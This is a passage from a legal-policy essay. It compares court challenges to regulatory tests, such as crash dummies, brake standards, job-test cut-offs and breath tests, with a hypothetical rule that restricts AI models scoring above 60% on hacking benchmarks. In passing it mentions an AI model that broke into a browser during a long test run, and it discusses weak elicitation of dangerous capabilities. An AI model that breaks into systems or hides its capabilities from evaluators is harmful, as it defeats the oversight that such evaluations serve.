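The Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) concerned an early version of the passive-restraint requirement that later reached the Supreme Court in *State Farm*. To comply, a car had to protect a dummy in a set of crashes, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. Instruments inside the dummy recorded the forces. The governing statute required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which the court took to mean that repeating a test exactly must give identical results, and that the results must come from instruments rather than anyone's opinion. A manufacturer has to certify its own cars and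 faces substantial penalties if they fail, so it needs to know that the government's test will agree with its own.

The dummy did not meet that standard. The specification allowed its neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head. The chest and head could also vary, so two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. The engineering society that wrote the specification had intended it for research, and its committee had warned that it could serve only as a guide. NHTSA, the road-safety agency in *State Farm*, replied that the dummy was the best available and that better specifications would follow. It also promised to disregard a failed government test if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused the failure. The court called that promise "illusory" because it left the decision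 to NHTSA's judgment.

The manufacturers also argued that the dummy was a poor guide to how people are injured. The judges did not decide this point because they had already found the dummy inadequate. *Chrysler* is therefore a strong precedent on repeatability but not a precedent on construct validity.

The court struck out the paragraph specifying the dummy, told NHTSA to write a more precise one, and ordered it to postpone passive restraints until a reasonable time afterwards. Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought that "objective" applied to the injury limits, not the measuring device, and he feared that the ruling would indefinitely delay equipment that could save lives. NHTSA's deadline for full passive protection had been August 1975, and the phase-in that followed *State Farm* began eleven years later. The dummy was only one cause of that delay, but a successful challenge to a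 test can do the public considerable harm by holding up protection.

In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (9th Cir. 1978), lorry makers and operators challenged a brake standard that required lorries to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels for long. NHTSA first proposed a limit of 217 feet from 60 miles per hour, then relaxed it to 293 feet after repeated complaints. In practice, manufacturers needed stronger front brakes and a computerised antilock device to comply. If the device failed, the stronger brakes could make a lorry swerve or jackknife.

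Some prototypes and production lorries met the standard comfortably, but antilock devices often malfunctioned on the road. One haulage company's spot check found that 65% of the devices on its new trailers malfunctioned, and its later survey found 48%. General Motors reported 59%. The court acknowledged that the numbers of vehicles were small, but NHTSA had little contrary evidence. It had tested three tractor-trailers built to the standard, had done no compliance testing in the first year, and otherwise relied on manufacturers' statements and an absence of accident reports. The court held the 60-mile-per-hour stopping distances invalid until NHTSA had better evidence that the new brakes were reliable and safe in use.

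The road test was also flawed. NHTSA specified the slipperiness of the track by a "skid number", 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The formula for this number contained a mathematical error and assumed a tyre that nobody made any more. The number also changed as the track aged. Using *Chrysler*'s definition, the court found the test objective, because the same skid number would always give the same result. But the test was not "practicable", as the statute also required, because no manufacturer could keep a track at exactly 75. To be safe, a manufacturer would have to test on a more slippery road than the rule called for. NHTSA said that it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, but the court replied that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could rely on, not informal assurances. The rest of the standard survived, and Levin (1978), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, told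 a trailer company on NHTSA's behalf that the decision affected only the road-testing requirements.

A third statute raised the standard of proof by requiring the Consumer Product Safety Commission to support its rules with "substantial evidence". *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) reports that the Fifth Circuit reads this phrase as requiring closer scrutiny than the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), that court overturned the commission's ban on a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. The commission had estimated the cancer risk from a single rat study, and had estimated exposure largely from homes whose occupants had complained, which were not typical. The same evidence would probably have had a better chance under the ordinary standard.

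### Imperfect tests that survived

In *Edison Electric*, the D.C. Circuit rejected one challenge to the leaching test even though everyone agreed that EPA's dilution factor ignored the breakdown of chloroform by underground microbes. Paper companies had submitted data on how fast the breakdown happens. EPA answered that the rate varies with temperature and acidity, that the companies' data did not capture this variation across the country, and that it would therefore assume no breakdown. The companies never disputed the gap in their data, and the court upheld the limit. In court they also proposed a statistical technique for dealing with the range of rates, but EPA had no duty to discuss it because they had not raised it in their comments to the agency.

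In the Sixth Circuit's *B. F. Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1976), tyre makers made the broader complaint that NHTSA's tests did not match performance on the road. Congress had ordered a grading system to help buyers compare tyres. For the treadwear grade, drivers took each tyre round a 400-mile course in Texas 16 times. NHTSA then projected the tyre's life from the wear and expressed it as a percentage of 30,000 miles, so a tyre expected to last 24,000 miles scored 80. Because the road surface changes with weather and use, each convoy included a car on reference tyres, whose wear showed how harsh the course was during the test.

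The judges observed that even a household yardstick changes length with heat and moisture. They asked for "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable grading procedures, not theoretical perfection", and found that most of the tests met that standard. They based this partly on the mild consequences of a bad grade, since NHTSA could not ban a tyre for scoring badly and the likely result was a lower price.

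The court still sent two points back to NHTSA. The first was the choice of one reference tyre, which NHTSA had based on a single trial with unsatisfactory results that it blamed on an unexplained vehicle malfunction. The second was the labelling, because the traction test measured straight-line braking but not grip in corners, and a good temperature grade did not mean a tyre was safe when overloaded or underinflated. The court did not require a cornering test, since no practical one existed, but it told NHTSA to consider warning buyers.

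### What separates the wins from the losses

| Test or estimate | Evidence against it | Agency's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash dummy, 1972 | Correctly built dummies could differ | Best available | Struck out |
| Tyre grades, 1976 | Tests varied and left things out | Controlled course, reference tyres | Mostly upheld |
| Lorry brakes, 1978 | 48% to 65% of devices failing in use | Three vehicles tested | Partly struck out |
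| Formaldehyde risk, 1983 | One rat study, untypical homes | Not enough under a stricter statute | Ban overturned |
| Leaching, mineral waste, 1993 | No known disposal in such landfills | Conjecture | Sent back |
| Leaching, chloroform, 1993 | Partial data on breakdown | Explained the gaps in the data | Upheld |
| Leaching, potliner, 1998 | Measurements from the landfill | Admitted the error, kept the test | Vacated |
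| Leaching, mineral waste, 2000 | Real landfills differed from the model | 14 uncertain incidents | Upheld |
| Leaching, gas-plant waste, 2000 | Industry no longer made the waste | A handbook | Vacated |

A challenger's best evidence was field data that contradicted the agency's test. EPA and NHTSA both lost when real measurements contradicted their tests and they had no comparable evidence in reply. But challengers also won without field data, in the first mineral-waste case and the gas-plant case, because the agency could not connect its test to what it was regulating. The same court had ruled against EPA for this reason in 1994, when the agency applied a model of how gases spread through the air to a chemical that, according to the evidence, was solid at the relevant temperature.

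The agency's reply to objections mattered more than the quality of its test. The chloroform limit was known to be incomplete, but it survived because EPA explained why it could do no better. An agency also has to give people a chance to object. McGarity and Wagner describe a case that EPA lost because it had refused a steel company's request based on a groundwater model it had never opened to public comment.

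Proposing a better test was of limited help to challengers. In *Battery Recyclers*, the industry wanted EPA to use a second leaching test alongside the first. The court accepted EPA's reply that the second test was no more accurate and that a single test was simpler to apply. But an agency could not always save a bad test by calling it the best available. That defense failed in *Chrysler*, where the statute required objectivity and NHTSA had the power to specify the test dummy in complete detail.

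Statutory wording probably decided *Chrysler*, and it contributed to *Paccar* and *Gulf South*. The Administrative Procedure Act alone imposes no general requirement that a test be objective or practicable, so a developer challenging the hypothetical 60% rule would first need to check whether Congress had written a similar requirement into the relevant statute.

### From landfills to benchmarks

The potliner case is the nearest precedent for a benchmark whose tasks have leaked, because both tests rest on an assumption that turned out to be false. An agency that knew about the leak and kept relying on the score without explanation would repeat EPA's mistake. It could correct the error more easily than EPA could, by running the model on new tasks, as OpenAI did after its trouble with ExploitBench.

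When evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do (**weak elicitation**), the test passes something that turns out to be more dangerous in use, as happened at Gum Springs. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States v. EPA* describes a similar problem with fuel additives. The law required proof that an additive would not cause violations over a vehicle's full life of five years or 50,000 miles, but EPA had relied only on tests of the additive's immediate effect. The court did not insist on a 50,000-mile trial every time, but it required a clear basis for doing without one. By the same reasoning, an agency that cleared an AI model after a two-hour trial should explain why longer runs, such as the one in which Astra broke into a browser, would not matter. A developer has no reason to complain that a test underestimates its own model, so the objection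 would have to come from somebody else, perhaps a competitor in the position of the small aluminium makers.

The **surrounding software**, meaning the tools, instructions and memory that let a model work through a long task, is closely comparable to the dummy's neck. If the 60% rule did not specify this software, the time limit or the number of attempts, two laboratories could both follow the rule and get different results, such as 56% and 64%. Under the motor-vehicle statute, that would invalidate the rule. Under ordinary review, the developer would have to argue that the results were too unstable to support the restriction, which is harder. A benchmark may also depend on a software package or grading model that its maker later withdraws, much like the discontinued tyre in *Paccar*.

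**Artificial tasks** are the defect that courts are most likely to excuse. EPA's test assumed an imaginary landfill, and 14 doubtful incidents were enough to justify that assumption. An agency that tested models on undefended computers would need some evidence that success on those computers is related to success on defended ones, but probably not a great deal. The developer would do better to argue that its product is different in kind, which is the argument that worked for gas-plant waste. For example, if the agency's evidence all came from models that can operate a computer, it would be weak evidence about a model that its developer offers only inside a tool for reading code.

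Niesel (2024), in *An Artificial Intelligence Report Card for Judicial Review*, uses older cases on agency models to suggest what judges should examine when agencies use AI: training data, design, intended uses, validation and performance. Most of this list applies equally well to a benchmark, but the older cases offer limited help with validation. In those cases, EPA could sample the liquid under a landfill within months of its rule, and a haulage company could count the broken devices in its yard. By contrast, restricting a model's release prevents the events that would show whether the restriction was necessary. Even after a release, attackers rarely disclose their tools, and an investigator who finds that a model helped with an attack still has to work out whether the attack would have succeeded without it. For biological weapons, nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle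 that question.

Potliner also changes little from year to year, but a new AI model may work differently from last year's models, so evidence that a benchmark predicted real attacks by those models may not hold for the new one.

Because of this scarcity, the developer will seldom have the kind of measurements the challengers used to win *Columbia Falls*, and the agency will seldom have even the 14 incidents the EPA relied on to win *Battery Recyclers*. Judges would probably accept substitutes from the agency, such as trials against defended networks or controlled studies of what novices can do with a model's help. *Edison Electric* suggests that an agency relying on the benchmark alone should lose, although a judge who saw the matter as a prediction at the frontiers of science might well disagree.

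Models already on the market are the most promising source of field data, but a lack of reported harm may not persuade a court. NHTSA pointed to the absence of accident reports to defend its brakes, and the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded. A developer would be making much the same argument if several models scoring just above 60% had been public for a year before the rule and it cited the fact that investigators had traced no serious attack to any of them.

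## Justifying the cut-off score

If models that score just above 60% went a year without incidents, that would be evidence against the agency's cut-off more than against its test. The 200 tasks might measure hacking skill well, and the agency might still have no good reason to start the restriction at 120 completed tasks instead of 140. Judges have dealt with this problem mostly in cases where a score decides what happens to one person, such as a job applicant, a teacher or a driver.

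### Tests for jobs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination, has required American employers to defend their cut-off scores since the early 1970s. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break this law unintentionally by using a test that excluded a disproportionate share of black applicants and had no proven relation to the work. A plaintiff must first show that the test has such an effect. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people.

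In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the US Supreme Court closely examined a paper mill's evidence for its employment tests. The mill required applicants for skilled jobs to pass two general ability tests. It had simply adopted the national norm of 18 as the cut-off for one of them, the Wonderlic. Shortly before trial the mill hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing workers' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them.

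The Court found the study materially defective. In four groups of jobs, one version of the Wonderlic matched the supervisors' rankings but a supposedly interchangeable version did not. The supervisors had no clear criteria for ranking workers. The study also concentrated on workers near the top of each promotion ladder. Even if the best of them scored well, that did not show that the test, or "some particular cutoff score on the test", fairly measured what a newcomer needed in a lower job.

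An AI agency could easily make this last mistake by checking its benchmark only on the strongest available models. If those models complete 90% of the tasks and also break into defended networks, the agency learns something about the test but very little about what a model scoring 60% can do.

The Second Circuit treated the cut-off as a separate issue in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), which concerned an entrance exam for the New York City police. It set a fairly lenient standard for the exam itself, which, according to *Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011), required a suitable job analysis, reasonably competent examiners, job-related questions, and scoring that could identify the better candidates. But the city had chosen its passing mark to produce the number of recruits it needed, and candidates' scores were so close together that a point or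 two decided who got in. The court held that even a valid exam can turn away people who are fully able to do the job if its cut-off is unrelated to performance. It suggested that the city might use a professional estimate of the ability required, or at least look for a natural break in the scores.

Other judges in the same circuit also treated the issues separately. *Association Against Discrimination in Employment v. City of Bridgeport* concerned a firefighters' exam that 27% of non-minority candidates and 9% of minority candidates passed. The trial judge faulted both the preparation of the test and the choice of passing score. In *Cuesta v. New York Office of Court Administration*, the judge upheld a passing score and then considered separately whether officials could rank the people who had passed. Ranking requires evidence that people with higher scores are likely to do better work.

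The natural-break method would suit AI benchmarks in some years. If every existing model scored either below 45% or above 75%, a cut-off of 60% would misclassify few of them, and the agency could defend it on that basis. But developers keep releasing models, and one will probably score between those figures.

### The twelve-minute run

The Third Circuit twice considered the cut-off for a running test for transit police in Philadelphia. In 1991 their employer, the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), hired an exercise physiologist, Paul Davis, to design a fitness test. Twenty experienced officers told him that an officer should be able to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this as a pace anybody could manage. He decided that the job required an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. He then lowered the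 figure to 42.5 because 50 would have had a "draconian" effect on women. To demonstrate 42.5, applicants had to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. In the two years at issue, 55.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women passed.

The trial judge upheld the test. On appeal, Judge Mansmann wrote for a divided court in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999) that a cut-off with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. SEPTA's statisticians had found that fitter officers made more arrests, and one of them testified that because the relationship was a straight line, it could justify any cut-off. Mansmann objected that such a relationship might show that fitness matters but gave no reason to set the cut-off at 42.5. She also doubted that the line was straight, since officers with a capacity below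 37 averaged 13.6 arrests and those at 48 or above averaged 13.9.

Davis's expertise alone could not justify the cut-off, because nobody had explained how he got from 50 to 42.5. SEPTA had also promoted and commended serving officers who failed the test. Through a clerical error it had hired a woman who failed the run, and she had become one of its two defensive-tactics instructors. The court told the trial judge to reconsider, taking into account the evidence about these officers.

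The trial judge held a five-day hearing and upheld the same 12-minute cut-off for the run, and this time the appeal court agreed with him. Judge Barry (2002), in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, relied largely on a study of 12 job standards. People who passed the run met 70% to 90% of these standards, and people who failed it met 5% to 20%. The women's lawyers argued that the cut-off could not be a minimum if some of those who failed could do the work. Barry replied that this argument would make anyone with some chance of doing the job a qualified officer. SEPTA, she held, could insist on people likely to be able to do it. She accepted that a cut-off requiring a predicted success rate of 100% would be unreasonable. Judge McKee, dissenting, called the danger to the public speculative, because serving officers had regularly fallen short of 42.5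 with no demonstrable harm.

The study was much better evidence than the arrest figures, but it had a weakness that Barry did not discuss. It compared everyone who passed with everyone who failed, so it grouped an applicant who finished in 12 minutes and 10 seconds with those who gave up and walked. A cut-off of 13 minutes might have produced a similar contrast. To show that 12 minutes was the right cut-off, SEPTA would have needed results for people just above and just below it. The court did not ask for them, which suggests that an agency that showed a sharp difference between models above and below 60% would satisfy most judges, even if it knew little about models at 58% or 61%.

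### The Uniform Guidelines

Much of the technical detail in these cases came from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines set out how an employer can justify a test that has a discriminatory effect, and few other documents in US law come as close to prescribing a validity argument. An employer can show that scores predict performance at work (criterion-related validity), that the test is a representative sample of the work (content validity), or that it measures a characteristic the job requires (construct validity). Cut-off scores should be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". The Guidelines also list the essential items an employer must document, with 34 for a criterion-related study, 19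 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

The federal government now opposes them. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the Guidelines' validation rules violate both Title VII and the Constitution. According to the opinion, selection tests are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a test is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring tests be job-related and professionally developed.

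The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel described as "still in effect today", but the EEOC plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described the plan in July as a statement of intent, not a change in the law, and the law firm Seyfarth noted that the commission had said very little about its reasons. The proposal has since reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines remain formally in force until a rescission is final, but employers can expect little federal enforcement of them.

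Title VII has not changed, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state-law claims are unaffected. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind judges either, so the Third Circuit's rule about minimum qualifications still stands. But that rule is hard to reconcile with the department's reading. Under that reading, the arrest figures that Mansmann rejected would probably have been enough to justify the cut-off score.

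An AI developer can't use Title VII to challenge a benchmark, because the statute protects people from discrimination at work. Judges examined SEPTA's 12-minute cut-off so closely only because the run excluded nearly all the women. Someone challenging the 60% rule would have to rely on ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, which is less demanding, to get a similar explanation.

### Teacher ratings

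Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, did win under New York's version of that weaker standard. The state gave her a "growth score" out of 20, which compared her pupils' test progress with that of similar pupils elsewhere. She scored 14 in 2012–13 and 1 the next year, although the two classes had statistically similar results. In *Lederman v. King* (2016), a trial judge in Albany set aside the second score as arbitrary and capricious. He cited the unexplained drop, and expert evidence that small classes distorted the scores and that the statistical model was biased against teachers whose pupils were already doing very well or very badly.

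He also objected that the state placed predetermined percentages of teachers in each of four categories, regardless of whether pupils across the state had done much better or much worse than the year before. A government that restricted the top-scoring tenth of AI models each year would invite the same objection, since the rule would restrict some models no matter how safe they all were.

*Lederman* has limits as a precedent. The state had changed its rating rules by the time of the judgment, so the judge ruled only on Lederman's own score. Other courts also need not follow a trial court's decision. Her score's fall from 14 to 1 was an extreme case. An AI developer will more often complain about a difference of two or three percentage points, which a judge may regard as ordinary noise.

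Teachers in Houston complained instead that they could not check their scores at all. Their school district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss, and bought them from a private company, SAS, which treated its method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational for a government to use. But he let the teachers go to trial on the claim that the district was denying them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, because they had no meaningful way to find out whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. A typing error or a bug in the code could have led to a teacher's dismissal, and the district would not correct a score once SAS had issued it. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they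 could not verify.

The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 could leave a developer in much the same position as the teachers. The government would have a better reason for secrecy than SAS did, because publishing the tasks would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. It could still show the developer a sample of tasks and the grading of each attempt, or let a cleared outside expert repeat the calculation. It is unclear whether the Constitution would require any of this, because the teachers had a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs, and a company's interest in releasing a product on a particular date may not be protected.

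### Breath tests

Courts have dealt with automatic cut-offs longest in drink-driving cases. A driver in New Jersey breaks the law at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or higher, even if she drives perfectly well. Because the legislature has settled that question, defence lawyers challenge the machine that measured her level.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest, a device that tests two breaths, each by two methods, and reports the lowest of the four readings, truncated to two decimal places. If the readings are 0.084, 0.083, 0.081 and 0.079, the result is 0.07 and the driver is under the limit. This procedure gives the driver the benefit of most measurement error. Outside experts examined the software, which SAS's customers in Houston could not do, and found a fault that affected tests with a third breath. The court accepted the device on condition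 that the software was corrected, the limit on how far two breaths could differ was tightened, and the device was calibrated every six months. It also lowered the minimum breath volume for women over 60 from 1.5 litres to 1.2, because many of them could not produce 1.5.

Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court considered whether Alcotest results were admissible if a calibration step had been skipped. A technician calibrates an Alcotest with vapour from a heated alcohol solution of known strength. Because the amount of alcohol in the vapour depends on the temperature, the technician must first check the solution with a thermometer traceable to the national standards institute. Prosecutors accused a police sergeant of skipping that check on machines in five counties. Without requiring proof that any reading was wrong, the court held the results inadmissible because the state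 had not shown that the machines were reliable without the check. The ruling put more than 20,000 breath tests in doubt.

AI evaluators have no national standard to trace their scores to, but an agency could do something similar by running a reference model with a known score before each official test. If that model usually completes 110 tasks and now completes 95, something is wrong with the set-up, and the agency should find out what before it tests anyone else's model. After *Cassidy*, an agency that had promised to run this check and then skipped it would find it harder to defend its results. A civil court would probably be more forgiving, though, than a court protecting a defendant.

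### How often a 60% line would be wrong

The standard error of about 3.4 percentage points on the model's 62% assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others. On that assumption, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score:

62% ± (1.96 × 3.4) = about 55% to 69%

The 60% cut-off is well inside that range, so the agency can't say with much confidence that the model would complete more than 60% of all possible tasks.

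A model whose true rate is below the line can also reach it by chance. A model with a true rate of 57% would complete 114 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.57 × 0.43), or about 7 tasks. It would reach 120, six more than its average, about one time in five. The table gives the chance of restriction for models of different ability, using the agency's line and two alternatives.

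| True rate | Line at 109 tasks (54.5%) | Line at 120 tasks (60%) | Line at 132 tasks (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 9% | under 1% |
| 57% | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| 60% | 95% | 53% | 5% |
| 63% | 99% | 83% | 21% |
| 65% | over 99% | 94% | 41% |

A cut-off of 132 solved tasks rarely flags a model whose true success rate is below 60%, but it misses most models whose true rate is 65%. A cut-off of 109 rarely misses a model above 60%, but it flags many that are below. The agency can reduce both errors together only by testing on more tasks. Shrinking the margin of error around a score of 62% from nearly seven points to two would take about 2,260 tasks, and realistic hacking tasks are expensive to write.

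The assumption of independence favors the agency. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 40 families of five, such as five variations on the same kind of database flaw, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The variance rises by a factor of 1 + (4 × 0.3), or 2.2. The 200 tasks carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, the interval widens to between 52% and 72%, and the model with a true rate of 57% crosses the cut-off about 30% of the time.

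The agency wrote its rule because it cares about computer systems that are not in the test, and once it says so, the wider interval is the relevant one. It might reasonably reply that the rule concerns only these 200 tasks. Sampling error would then be irrelevant, and only the variation between runs would matter, which may be much smaller. For example, if the model always solves 100 of the tasks, never solves 60, and solves each of the remaining 40 with a probability of 60%, its average is 124 and a rerun would put it below 120 only about 7% of the time.

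The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. For example, a model might always solve 80 tasks, never solve 60, and solve each of the other 60 half the time.

| Attempts allowed per task | Expected tasks completed | Score | Restricted on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 55% | No |
| 2 | 125 | 62.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 132.5 | 66% | Yes |

Allowing the model several attempts may well be right, because an attacker can also try again. But the agency has to fix the number of attempts in advance and choose its cut-off for that number. A cut-off based on experts who had one attempt each does not apply to a model that had three.

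Changing the prompt causes another kind of error. If rewording the instructions makes the model fail 12 tasks it had solved and solve six it had failed, its score drops from 124 to 118, or 59%, and the restriction no longer applies. Adding tasks would not average out this error. The agency could specify one prompt, or test several and report the range. The two versions of the Wonderlic in *Albemarle* show why the agency should not assume that two forms of a test are interchangeable because they look alike.

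### When caution is a good enough reason

The agency's natural defence is that it has to draw a line somewhere and would rather restrict a few harmless models than allow the release of a dangerous one. Courts readily accept the first argument. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), telephone companies challenged numerical triggers that the Federal Communications Commission had chosen for relaxing price controls. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the numbers fell within a zone of reasonableness. So a developer would lose if it argued that a 61% cut-off would have been as sensible as 60%.

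The second half needs more support. The leading case is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, mainly on the assumption that no level was safe. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside. Four justices said the agency first had to find that the old level posed a significant risk. They added that it need not wait for certainty and could make conservative assumptions, erring towards too much protection, if reputable scientific opinion supported them. The agency had in effect argued that less exposure is always better, the reverse of SEPTA's argument, and it had the same difficulty explaining why it stopped at 1 part per million.

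A regulator that sets a cut-off at a percentile must also explain why. In *Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's limits on metals in sewage sludge, some of them set at the 99th percentile of the levels found in a national survey. The court sent back percentile-based limits because EPA had not connected them to any risk. OpenAI's cut-offs at the 80th percentile of human experts would be open to the same criticism if a regulator adopted them.

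Public safety also helped SEPTA, though less than SEPTA had hoped. Judge Weis, dissenting in 1999, would have let employers justify their standards more easily whenever safety was at stake. Mansmann refused, reasoning that the ordinary standard already took safety into account, since an officer who endangered the public was not doing the job successfully. Three years later Barry wrote that the public should not have to engage in "high-stakes gambling", but she did so after describing the study of the 12 job standards, so safety was a reason to prefer one kind of error once there was evidence about both.

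The AI agency might need only a page to explain its cut-off sufficiently. It would estimate roughly how many models the cut-off is likely to misclassify in each direction, describe the harm from each kind of mistake, and explain why the statute allows it to prefer one kind over the other. A wrongly restricted developer might lose three months of sales, and a wrongly released model might help someone shut down a hospital. If the agency also had trials in which models scoring between 60% and 65% sometimes broke into defended networks and models below 55% never did, a court should uphold the cut-off even with a false-positive rate of one in five. Without such trials, the agency would be asking the court to accept 60% without supporting evidence, as SEPTA did with Davis's 42.5.

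The agency should also avoid counting the same caution twice. It may already have allowed three attempts per task, treated refusals as successes and tested the model without its safeguards. Each choice is defensible, and each raises the score. If the agency then sets a low cut-off because tests tend to understate what models can do, the developer can fairly answer that the test design already allows for this.

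For models near the cut-off, a second test may be easier to defend than a lower cut-off. If the agency restricted only models that reached 120 on two separate sets of 200 tasks, a model with a true rate of 57% would be restricted about 5% of the time instead of 22%. But a model with a true rate of 63% would go unrestricted 31% of the time instead of 17%. An agency more worried about leaving such a model unrestricted could restrict any model that reached 120 on either set. It would then restrict the 63% model 97% of the time and the 57% model 39% of the time.

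## Information-quality rules and requests for correction

If an agency has published a score that a developer doubts, the developer can request a correction without going to court under the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed as part of a spending law in December 2000. The Act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and rules, to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies give the public. OMB issued them in 2002, and each agency then wrote its own version.

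The version of these rules that matters most for AI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and has published evaluations of several Chinese ones.

### What counts as quality

NIST's guidelines follow OMB's in dividing information quality into utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility means usefulness to the intended readers, and integrity here means only protection against tampering. A dispute over a test would mostly concern objectivity, which applies to both substance and presentation. NIST must use sound statistical and research methods and present the results clearly, completely and in context. An accurate score published under a misleading headline could therefore breach the guidelines.

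A stricter standard applies to "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. The agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the result. A result counts as reproducible if an independent analyst using the same data and methods would get a similar answer. Suppose outsiders regraded the transcripts behind the hypothetical model's 62% score and again counted about 124 completed tasks. The score would pass even if the model completed only 115 tasks when someone ran it again, because the standard covers the agency's grading and arithmetic but not the repeatability of the test.

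When an agency can't release its data, for example because developers could train their models on the test tasks, OMB's guidelines require it to run especially rigorous checks on the result and disclose which checks it ran.

In a 2019 memorandum, OMB explained that information is influential in a federal decision if it is a principal basis for that decision, meaning officials would have struggled to reach the same conclusion without it. NIST (2019) responded that it believed it produced no influential scientific information. In its current guidelines, NIST says this is because it is not a regulator. That reason is weak because the definition also covers information that affects private companies' decisions.

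### Asking for a correction

Anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information can request a correction. This includes far more people than could bring a lawsuit, and it does not exclude Chinese companies. The requester must identify the information, explain how it affects them and show how it breaches the guidelines. The requester bears the burden of proof, which is heavier if outside experts have formally reviewed the information, because NIST then presumes that the information is objective.

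The head of the NIST division responsible for the information investigates each request for correction and decides it without a hearing, usually within 60 days. Under the 2019 memorandum, an agency may take more than 120 days only if the requester agrees. It must also answer each argument about the data and show OMB its draft reply. A requester who loses has 30 days to appeal to a NIST associate director, who also decides without a hearing. Nobody who worked on the first decision may take part in the appeal.

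The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein went through the whole correction process over a benchmark figure. NIST had been choosing encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers, and in March 2025 it published a report comparing the candidates' speed. Bernstein (2025), whose team had submitted a candidate called Classic McEliece, complained that the report overstated the computing time for one operation by a factor of about four, because the figure came from software his team had since replaced. NIST had copied the figure from an outside project whose website warned that its numbers were out of date. He also pointed out that NIST's own policy requires a statement of uncertainty with its measurements, and that the report's table had none.

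NIST (2025) refused the request 89 days later, classing the report as a "fundamental research communication", to which the guidelines do not apply. It also defended the figure, writing that it had quoted the source correctly and that the warning had appeared only after it collected the data. It called the numbers "representative, not definitive" and expressed confidence that they described the current software, but it gave no measurements to support this and did not respond to the point about uncertainty. NIST rejected Bernstein's appeal in January 2026, more than eight months after his first letter, though a 43-day government shutdown caused part of the delay.

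### The evaluations of Chinese models

Nobody appears to have asked NIST to correct a CAISI evaluation. The page where NIST posts correction requests, last updated in July 2026, lists only one year, 2025, the year of Bernstein's request.

A developer that did ask for a correction might get the same answer as Bernstein, since the guidelines exclude technical publications, findings and reports by NIST employees. But they cover scientific information on NIST's website, and CAISI presents its conclusions as its own, not as the views of individual researchers. The Commerce Department has also used those conclusions to make a political case. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, quotes the Secretary of Commerce as saying that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His remark is probably beyond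 correction because it is an opinion, but it makes it harder for NIST to argue that the evaluation was ordinary research, or that nobody meant it to influence companies' decisions.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The easiest claim to challenge is that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The summary supports this with a single American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. A headline about "comparable U.S. models" should rest on more than one. When CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it again found only one American model suitable for comparison, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. This does not disprove the earlier result, which concerned older models.

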